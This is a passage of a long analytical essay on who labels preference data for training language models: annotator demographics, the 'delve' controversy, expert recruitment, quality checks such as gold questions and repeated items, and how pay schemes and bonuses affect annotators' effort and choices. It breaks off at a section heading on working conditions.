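Few vendors publish figures on attrition, but PRISM gives some idea of it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the 1,500 participants back two years later, and 530 took part. The returning group resembled the original one on most measures. The share of women went from 48% to 50%, and the share of white participants from 65% to 63%. The share of under-25s fell from 20% to 15%, though some of that may be because everyone was two years older. Of the participants born in Africa, 42% came back, compared with 23% of those born in Asia, which left only 14 people born in Asia in the returning group.

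A match on demographics doesn't show a match on traits that nobody measured, such as patience with chatbots. The people who stayed had also changed, with the share using language models daily rising from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Their stated wishes for how an AI should behave seem to have changed much less. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still held, although people may be inclined to agree with their own words.

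### Evidence that background changes labels

Each PRISM participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on their own values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied to the participant's opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. They had no guidelines on what a good reply was. The top-rated model then continued the conversation.

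The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia. Much of this could be chance. Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced unstable rankings, and PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia. Participants also chose their own topics, which varied with age, gender and region. A model can therefore look unpopular with a group because it handles that group's favourite subject badly.

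A simulation with the same data comes closer to the developer's problem. The researchers drew small groups from the US sample, used each group's ratings to pick one model, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the full sample less well than those picked by groups of 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole but left non-white participants worse off, a loss that a population average can hide. No model pleased most people. A US participant shown the most popular model beside three others would choose it only 45% of the time.

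Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided the problem of topics by drawing everyone's items from one set of prompts and replies. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate replies for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on an ordered scale, so they most likely refer to odds. If so, where women had a 50% chance of giving a higher toxicity rating, men would have a 45% chance, and where white participants had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, Black participants would have a 59% chance.

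All the prompts in the study concerned gender, a subject on which one would expect men and women to differ, yet only 7 of the 20 pairings of a rated quality with a participant trait (gender, age, politics or ethnicity) showed a significant effect. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, models that Ali and colleagues tuned on feedback from liberal, white or female participants improved by 3 to 5 percentage points more than models tuned on feedback from conservative, Black or male participants.

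*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest comparison by age. In it, 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate, so a small difference in preference could move one of them several places. Participants again chose their own topics, which may account for some of the difference between young and old. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically balanced samples.

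Politics has a clearer effect on judgements of offensive language. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would be lenient with abuse of Black people and strict with the way many Black people write, and changing its overall strictness would not fix both problems.

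In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to language models and compared the answers with those of demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans than earlier models did. Petrova and colleagues cite this as direct evidence that raters' demographics affect preferences, but that is too strong, because the study examined the models' answers and not who had labelled their training data. Annotation guidelines could have moved the answers in the same direction whoever the annotators were.

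### Evidence that background explains little

Other researchers find that demographics explain little of the disagreement between annotators. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarises work on both sides. One 2023 study found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed systematically by age, gender, race and education. Another 2023 analysis of eight datasets found that such traits, together with income, politics and location, explained only a limited part of the variation.

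In a study of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels, and demographics and unexplained error accounted for the other 8%. Gender and age had no significant effect. But the odds that annotators from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, annotators from Africa would have about a 6% chance.

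A trait can explain very little of the variance in labels and still cause serious bias, because variance explained depends on how many annotators have the trait. Suppose that 2% of annotators call a set of tweets sexist 6% of the time, and everyone else does so 50% of the time. Group membership then explains about 1.5% of the variance in the labels. But if a vendor moved the whole project to an office staffed only by people from the smaller group, the overall rate would fall from about 49% to 6%. The share of variance measures how much a trait matters in the present mix of annotators, and is a poor guide to what would happen with a different mix.

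Averages can also hide disagreements between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of many scenarios. Overall, raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. Groups could still disagree about particular scenarios, with the disagreements cancelling out in the total.

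PRISM-X tested how much individual differences matter in training. The researchers tuned one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. The 530 returning participants then compared both with the untuned model and with one that received a written description of the participant. After the first reply, 31.8% chose the individually adjusted model, 28.5% the pooled one, 22.0% the untuned one and 17.7% the one with the description. Most of the benefit came from feedback that people had in common. After talking to all four models, participants rated the individually adjusted model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Telling a model someone's age, gender and employment didn't help, although the models with descriptions also wrote shorter answers, which explains much of their poor result.

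This is weaker evidence for shared tastes than it appears, because people can express a preference only between the answers they are shown. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Respondents chose between replies that the researchers had written or edited to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone in mourning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models the researchers tested varied much less, and the models' usual answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences.

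When the researchers asked a model for four replies in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets had no reply that reflected traditional values or put security first. They then took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge choose whichever reply better fitted a given set of values. Models trained on those choices hardly moved towards the values, because PRISM's replies were too alike. When the researchers instead asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the tuned models beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. So even if a developer recruits a representative pool of annotators, their choices can reveal little about how they differ when the replies they compare are too alike.

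Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 annotators came from a labelling platform, not the YouGov survey. They went through a training phase, and the team checked their attention and audited their written reasons. Of these annotators, 2,215 are in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers avoid calling even those subsets representative.

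### The case of "delve"

In 2020 the word "delves" appeared about 0.2 times per million words in the abstracts of biomedical papers. By early 2024 it appeared 14.4 times per million, and most observers blamed ChatGPT. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT's habit came from annotators in Africa. "Delve" is supposedly common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where companies had found cheap labour for training chatbots. Annotators there might therefore have rewarded answers that sounded right to them.

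The recruitment explanation requires several things to be true. The model's habit of using such words must have come from preference training rather than from the text it was trained on earlier. The annotators must have favoured those words more strongly than people elsewhere would have, and they must have done so because of their dialect rather than their age or the way they worked.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, examined 21 words that had spread in the same way. The words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text is an unlikely cause. They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The version with fine-tuning and RLHF predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while the version without them predicted both about equally well. This is consistent with human feedback playing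 a part, but fine-tuning on sample dialogues could have had the same effect.

They then looked for the words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is a weak test for "delve" itself, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together occur about once per million words. If everyday English is similar, we would expect about three examples from a country that used the word three times as often, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

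An experiment with 201 people in India was inconclusive. Overall, participants choosing between abstracts with and without the suspect words slightly preferred those without, but the difference could be due to chance. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward later made a larger attempt in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, with 90% of the participants in Africa. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. In each pair, one abstract had more of the words that a tuned Llama model overuses, and participants chose it 52.4% of the time. Even this small preference could matter, because with the penalty weight of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, ideal training would multiply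 the favoured text's odds by about 2.6.

The result is less secure than the published significance test suggests. That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though they came from about 213 people. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same pair, but they reported only whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with one half. By the model's figures, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above one half, and researchers usually require about two. Screening also removed 46.8% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and those people may have had different tastes from the rest.

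Even a firm result would not have settled whether geography mattered. The researchers had removed every abstract containing "delve" because the word had become notorious. More importantly, they had no comparison group in London or Chicago, so the study cannot show that African readers like these words more than other readers do. Juzek and Ward say that age, location, dialect and the task itself remain possible explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all the words were already spreading before ChatGPT. People anywhere who skim unfamiliar text may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality.

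An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs to people of different ages in Lagos and London, some in a hurry and some with time to read. It would not show who labelled the data behind the models in question, because only the developers can provide that information and they have not disclosed it.

### The move to experts

The typical recruit has changed since that debate began. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people whom vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier now recruit for AI companies. The change is an obvious improvement for a developer who needs to know whether a contract is sound.

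The crowd was already better educated than average, and a pool of professionals represents the public even less well because it excludes nearly everyone without a degree or specialist experience. This matters when the same people also judge tone or clarity. A doctor can confirm that an explanation of a disease is correct, but may be a bad judge of whether a frightened patient would understand it. Experts and crowdworkers can also reward quite different things, as Narayanan found with the news summaries.

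Professionals who sign up as annotators may not represent their professions. According to Bianet, they include people who have been through layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates who can't find a job. A partner in a busy law firm is unlikely to apply. This shouldn't matter on a point of settled law, where any competent lawyer will give the same answer, but a recent graduate and a partner may disagree about what makes a contract well drafted. A developer who describes the labels as the judgement of lawyers has sampled only lawyers who had time for the work.

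### When the pool should be representative

A developer who wants a policy applied or a fact checked does not need a representative pool of annotators. Eckman and colleagues, who are survey specialists, accept that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks. A representative pool becomes essential when the labels are supposed to show what a population wants and the population is divided along lines that also affect who joins the pool. Labels meant to carry the public's authority need a representative pool even without such a division.

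Projects rarely collect more than a few labels per item, often about three, which is too few people to represent a country. But a reward model learns from all the items together, so the pool as a whole can still be representative if items are assigned at random. If annotators choose their own tasks, the people who care most about politics may end up labelling the political questions, even if the pool is balanced.

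Survey researchers routinely reweight lopsided samples, as Petrova and colleagues did with census figures, but machine-learning researchers usually don't. In the screening example, a developer could restore type B's share to 40% by counting each of the 98 type B annotators who passed about 3.8 times as heavily as a member of type A. The uneven weights would make the estimate noisier, so using all 658 annotators would be about as precise as using 440 equally weighted ones.

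That is a small drawback, but the correction works only because the example assumes that passing is luck, so the Bs who passed are no different from the Bs who failed. In a real test of agreement, the Bs who pass are likely to be those who think most like the designers. Giving them extra weight would restore the pool's demographic balance but not the opinions that the test had removed.

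## Pay, bonuses and quality checks

Annotators know how carefully they read an answer, but the companies that pay them mostly don't. A label that took ten minutes of fact-checking looks the same in the dataset as one that took a glance. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the developer or its vendor) pays an agent (the annotator) for effort that the principal cannot observe.

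The buyer can pay for finished tasks, for time, or for results on a check. If a vendor pays $2 per comparison, an annotator who spends ten minutes on each one earns $12 an hour, while one who skims each in two minutes earns $60. A flat $12 an hour removes the reward for rushing, but an annotator who stops reading halfway through still earns as much as one who reads everything. A bonus tied to a check can reward care, but only if the check detects it.

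### When careless work becomes bias

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator's effort with one number, $\eta$. The annotator judges an item carefully with probability $\eta$, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of careful judgements favour the longer of two answers, the longer answer wins with probability

$$\eta\,p + (1-\eta)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $p$ is 40% and $\eta$ is 0.7, the longer answer wins 43% of the time. Coin-flipping moves the result towards a tie but cannot move it past one, so the answer that careful judges prefer still wins more often.

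However, people in a hurry are more likely to use a shortcut than to flip coins. Choosing the longer answer is a plausible shortcut, since raters often score longer answers higher. If careless annotators pick the longer answer 90% of the time, it wins $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 55\%$ of comparisons. This reverses the majority even though annotators judged 70% of the items carefully, and more labels from the same workforce would not correct it. In this example, the longer answer wins most comparisons whenever $\eta$ is below 0.8.

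Training widens the difference. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, ideal training would divide the longer answer's odds by about 58 on careful labels and by about 17 on the labels with coin-flips. On the labels with the length shortcut, it would multiply the odds by about 7.

Nobody knows what $\eta$ is in commercial work. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of labels in many preference datasets are noise. If random guessing caused all of it, annotators would be guessing on more than 40% of items, because a guess is wrong only half the time. Some of the noise is probably honest disagreement, which would make the share of guesses smaller.

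### Comparing annotators with an expert

The obvious check is to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the annotator agrees. If $p$ is the chance that a careful annotator picks the first answer and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

When items are close calls, an annotator's effort hardly affects how often they agree with the expert. If $p$ and $p_e$ are both 60%, an annotator who judges every item carefully agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who judges only 80% of items carefully agrees 51.6% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, would take about 170,000 checked items. If $p$ and $p_e$ are both 95%, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 checked items are enough.

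Liu and colleagues estimated how many items a checker would need for real data, using the dataset or a reward model's estimates to determine how close each comparison was. For the PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra datasets, a checker would need 100 to 500 items per annotator to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. The number was much smaller for the Skywork data, where most pairs have a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because they assume the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer.

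An annotator might label 1,000 items a week, so a weekly check could mean having experts re-examine several hundred items per annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. The developer would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

An expert check rewards agreement with the expert, which is what a developer wants if the expert applies the company's policy correctly. It works badly for labels meant to record what different people think. If a careful annotator would pick the first answer 80% of the time and the expert would pick it 20% of the time, they would agree on 32% of such items, while an annotator who flipped a coin would agree with the expert on 50%. A bonus for matching the expert would therefore reward the careful annotator for answering at random instead. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely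 that an annotator and an expert would disagree on most items, but the two might well disagree on most items about a subject such as religion.

### Repeating the same items

Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators against themselves. Each annotator sees some items twice, much as in the test that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, and the developer counts how often the two labels match. The expected rate is

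$$\frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, an annotator who always judges carefully gives the same label on 95% of repeated items, and one who judges carefully 80% of the time does so on 86%. About 110 repeated items would separate the two, however close the comparisons are. The developer also saves the cost of an expert, though it pays for some labels twice.

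The formula assumes that a careless annotator chooses at random again on the second showing. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times and score 100%, above the careful annotator's 95%. The check therefore catches people who add random error but gives its highest score to people who follow any fixed rule. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental result, but it matters to any developer considering paying for consistency.

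Swapping the positions of the two answers when an item is repeated would catch an annotator who always picks the one on the left, but not one who chooses by length. Repeating an item, with or without the swap, does not catch an annotator who recognises it and remembers their earlier choice.

### Choosing gold questions

A gold question can expose the length shortcut if the correct answer is the shorter one. Whether gold questions catch the shortcut therefore depends on which items are chosen and who decides the correct answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements. The answer must be certain, because a wrong choice on a close call is weak evidence of low effort. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will take care over the gold questions and rush the others.

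To find such items cheaply, the researchers use a reward model to estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that people would prefer the first answer. The developer then selects the pairs with the highest certainty, $2\,|\hat{p}-\tfrac{1}{2}|$. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

But a reward model can be confident and wrong, and gold questions chosen this way favour annotators who share its errors. Suppose the model overrates long answers, so that the answer key marks the longer one as correct on 90% of the gold questions. An annotator who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, scores 90%. A careful annotator who disagrees with the key on 15% of the questions scores 85% and may lose a bonus to the first. This too is an inference, since the team did not test for it.

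The model's high agreement with the recorded labels is only partly reassuring, because the people who supplied those labels may have shared its bias toward longer answers. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's candidates, which would remove some of its errors. The experts could also make sure that the shorter answer is correct about half the time.

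The researchers tested the questions on Prolific with 90 annotators, who chose the safer of two replies to prompts such as a request for help smuggling weapons. Each annotator judged nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base payment by answering both correctly. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

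| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told annotators what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated the stronger annotators from the weaker ones more clearly, with a gap of 11 percentage points against 7. Both gaps are smaller than one question in seven, and they come from groups of 45 that the researchers then split again. The instructed questions were also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose at random which response annotators were instructed to select. In one case it was a reply explaining how to humiliate a former partner online, so an annotator who missed the added line and correctly picked the safer reply would have failed.

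Liu and colleagues suggest that real gold questions may encourage careful behaviour. Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone had the same chance of a bonus. It measured how well the questions sort annotators, and how accurate annotators were on pairs where the dataset's earlier annotators and a reward model trained on that dataset agreed strongly. A label that repeated an error common to both would therefore have counted as correct.

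### Turning a score into pay

A developer that has chosen a quality check must decide how an annotator's score affects pay. The simplest scheme pays a fixed bonus to annotators who reach a pass mark. Another is linear pay, which rises steadily with the score.

Liu and colleagues compare the schemes by how much the developer loses because it can't observe effort directly. With $n$ checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a pass mark and $1/n$ under linear pay. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with a pass mark and by 75% with linear pay.

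The pass mark does worse because annotators adjust their effort to it. When a score rests on many items, an annotator working well above the mark can ease off with little risk of failing. The developer has to keep adjusting the mark or the bonus to prevent this, but a pass mark does give the developer closer control over how much effort annotators settle on. Both results assume that the score rises with effort, which fails on repeated items when an annotator always picks the longer answer.

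Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, add what workers believe about their chances of payment. In their model, a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$w\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where $w$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. The base payment has a probability attached because a buyer on Mechanical Turk can reject the work and pay nothing, which also damages the worker's approval rating.

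This lets us calculate how large a bonus needs to be. Suppose careful reading adds half an hour to a batch of comparisons, and the annotator values the time at $12 an hour. If care raises the chance of a bonus from 60% to 90%, the bonus must be at least $20 to cover the $6 of extra time. With a more accurate check, where care raises the chance from 10% to 90%, a bonus of $7.50 would be enough.

### When bonuses improve work

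Ho and colleagues tested bonuses on Mechanical Turk. They gave 1,000 workers an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes and a base payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 for those who had to earn the bonus.

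Unconditional money improved the work, and Ho and colleagues suspect this was because workers feared rejection and tried harder when they had more to lose. In support of this, workers did less when the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one mistake. Without a bonus, the guarantee lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact pass mark. A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Pass marks of 25% and 75% both helped, but a pass mark of 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

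Workers told to find 25% of the mistakes that others had found did much better than workers told to find five, although others had found 20, so the two targets were the same. The first group did not know the total and may have aimed high to be safe. If annotators react the same way, a vendor has a reason to keep its pass marks vague.

Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between pairs of images. They had no clear effect on how well workers transcribed handwriting or short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy on the handwriting was already 95%, which left little room for improvement, but on the recordings it was only 75%. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when extra effort produces better results. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes, at a rate of 0.42 per extra minute, whereas time and accuracy were unrelated in the two transcription tasks.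 The researchers recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus.

That pilot is hard to run for preference labels, because the developer usually has no independent measure of quality to plot. Effort probably matters for some parts of the job. An annotator who looks up a drug dose is more likely to catch an error than one who doesn't, but thinking for another five minutes may not make someone a better judge of which joke is funnier.

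In earlier experiments, reported in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. However, workers with a quota to complete did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate. Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, describe the weak link between price and quality as a known puzzle in crowdwork research.

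Ho and colleagues think the difference arose because the tasks in the earlier studies were easy or came with extra instructions, so workers had little reason to wonder whether their work was good enough. In their own study, workers did not know how many mistakes they had to find. Annotators judging open-ended answers are often in a similar position, which suggests that pay could affect their effort.

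### What workers say about pay

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked American workers on Mechanical Turk how they respond to pay and quality checks. They kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Of these workers, 73.0% said bonuses would raise their effort, and 49.3% said higher pay would. The median minimum pay they would accept for a task was $12 an hour.

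Ho and colleagues found that a bonus and an equal unconditional payment improved proofreading by the same amount, so what workers say about bonuses may not match what they do. Some of Huang and colleagues' respondents doubted that they would ever receive a promised bonus. By the formula above, a worker who expects a buyer to pay only half of its promised bonuses will treat a $20 bonus as worth $10.

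Very high pay can backfire when workers compete for the same pool of tasks. One respondent explained that people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend paying around $15 an hour and not much more. If a vendor gives each annotator a fixed allocation of tasks, the problem should largely disappear.

Checks on speed appear to work badly. When a task had a minimum completion time, 41.5% of respondents said they spent the spare minutes on other things. A vendor that treats time on a task as evidence of care would count those minutes as reading. Also, 22.4% said a buyer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

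### Paying annotators to agree

Some bonus schemes could change which answer annotators choose, not only how carefully they choose it. Suppose a vendor pays annotators a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, and 60% of annotators prefer the longer answer. If colleagues answer truthfully, an annotator who prefers the shorter answer will match 40% of the time by choosing it and 60% of the time by choosing the longer one. Once everyone reasons this way, the longer answer wins every comparison and all the annotators collect the bonus.

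This requires annotators to know or guess what the majority prefers. They often can, particularly if they receive feedback on rejected work. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Aaron Shaw and others that compared 14 incentive schemes, four of which tied payment to performance. Of these, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a statistically significant difference to performance. Such penalties can evidently change what workers submit, and on a question of taste they could erase the minority's view.

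There is very little evidence on whether pay changes the direction of preference labels. Ho and colleagues counted spelling mistakes and image differences. The Prolific experiment used preference pairs, but it offered everyone the same bonus and scored their choices against an answer key. Neither experiment tested whether different payment schemes lead people to choose longer, more flattering or more confident answers.

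The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closer. Having to type in corrections led participants to accept more of the AI's wrong figures, which took less effort than rejecting them. Pay per task rewards saving effort, so it could plausibly have a similar effect on preference labels. That remains a guess until somebody assigns annotators to different payment schemes and gives them the same pairs.

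### Rewarding only what is measured

Some parts of an annotator's work are harder to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs whose parts compete for a worker's attention. If the employer rewards one part, the worker shifts attention to it from the others. Examples include teachers who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking when their pay depends on test scores, and factory workers on piece rates who produce more at the expense of quality.

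An annotator may have to judge both whether an answer follows the user's instructions and whether its claims are true. A reviewer can check the first judgement quickly, but checking the second may take an hour of research. If a bonus depends on the reviewer's score, the annotator has a reason to concentrate on instructions and skip the research. The labels will then be systematically biased towards answers that follow instructions but contain undetected errors.

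Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure part of the job perfectly. The harder it is to measure one part, the weaker the case for rewarding any other part that competes with it for attention. If careful reading instead helps an annotator with both parts, a bonus for one will also improve the other.

They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the parts that are easy to measure and another does the rest. For annotation, this could mean strong bonuses for people who check calculations and fixed pay for people who judge tone. Dividing the work this way would fit well with Coyne's proposal to give each quality its own procedure, though his reasons have nothing to do with pay.

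An employer that can't measure how well somebody does a job can restrict what else they do during working hours, instead of rewarding good work. The monitoring software that Mercor required Katya to install may serve this purpose. Such software may keep an annotator at the task, but it doesn't show whether they are thinking about the answers.

### Who stays under a piece rate

Payment schemes also affect who takes the job. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum close to the old wage. Output rose by 36%. More than half of the gain came from the average installer working harder, and some came from hiring and keeping more productive people. The published version (Lazear, 2000) put the overall rise in output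 per worker at 44%.

Piece rates appeal to fast workers, who earn more that way than they would on the same wage as everyone else. That suited Safelite, which could easily monitor the work. A vendor that pays per comparison will also tend to attract and keep fast workers, but it may not be able to tell quick thinkers from people who barely read the answers. Lazear notes that higher quality may be one reason other firms keep hourly pay.

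Fast annotators influence a dataset out of proportion to their number. In the example at the start, careful annotators finish 6 comparisons an hour and skimmers finish 30. If 10% of the workforce skims and everyone works the same hours, skimmers supply 36% of the labels. Suppose again that careful annotators pick the longer answer 40% of the time and skimmers pick it 90% of the time. The longer answer then wins about 58% of comparisons. Capping the number of labels per person, or giving each person equal weight, would reduce the longer answer's share of wins to 45%.

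### Pay in 2026 and who sets it

Advertised pay for training AI models now varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's figures on specialists' pay. 凤凰网 reports that the copywriting advertisement that led Katya to Mercor's website offered $45 an hour and up. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, puts the lowest tier at about $15 an hour, but this is only a rough guide because it comes from a recruiting company's blog.

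| Work | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 |
| Copywriters | From $45 |
| Entry-level annotators | About $15 |

Earnings on Mechanical Turk have been far lower. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that put the median at $1.77 an hour. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

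Advertised rates overstate what people earn when the work is irregular. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

The rate also depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24, a ratio of 12.5. That category is broad, so part of the gap may reflect different jobs. But such large differences suggest that annotators can't easily move to whichever platform pays best.

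Higher pay may lead to more careful work, but it also gives people more to lose by disagreeing with a reviewer. If the workers in Ho and colleagues' experiment tried harder because they feared their work would be rejected, a lawyer earning $400 an hour has a much stronger reason to submit what the reviewer expects. More pay would then bring labels closer to the reviewer's judgement, including its mistakes.

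Low pay can persist because workers on some platforms hardly respond to changes in pay. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured the elasticity of labour supply (the percentage change in the number of willing workers when pay changes by 1%) on Mechanical Turk. They examined how quickly workers took up hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, allowing for differences in the tasks, and reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, which means that an employer that cuts pay by 10% would lose only 1% of its workers (VoxEU, *Monopsony in online labour markets*).

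Economists call this wage-setting power monopsony. In the textbook model, an employer facing an elasticity $\varepsilon$ maximises profit by paying workers a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of what their work is worth. At an elasticity of 0.1, that share is about 9%. Many buyers probably pay more, since some follow a minimum wage or a university's rules, but competition for workers puts little pressure on them to do so. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers may have strong personal preferences between tasks, or may find it too hard to work out which task is the best deal. They also cite earlier research in which 10% of the buyers posted over 98% of the tasks.

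An elasticity of 0.1 also means that doubling pay would attract only about 7% more workers, so a developer unhappy with the mix of people in its pool could not change it much by paying more. These estimates predate the market for experts, who may respond quite differently. A lawyer with plenty of clients can turn down a poor rate, but many of the people Bianet describes have been laid off or can't find other work, so they are less able to refuse.

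## Contract work and working conditions

Annotators who can't afford to refuse work also have a reason not to argue about it. Reviewers can send labels back and vendors can end the job, so annotators learn which answers will be accepted. Sociologists have observed this, mostly among people who label images or do mixed online tasks. Their fieldwork explains how workers decide what to submit but rarely measures the labels, so any claim that a working condition biases preference labels in a particular direction is still largely conjecture.

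### Guessing what the client wants

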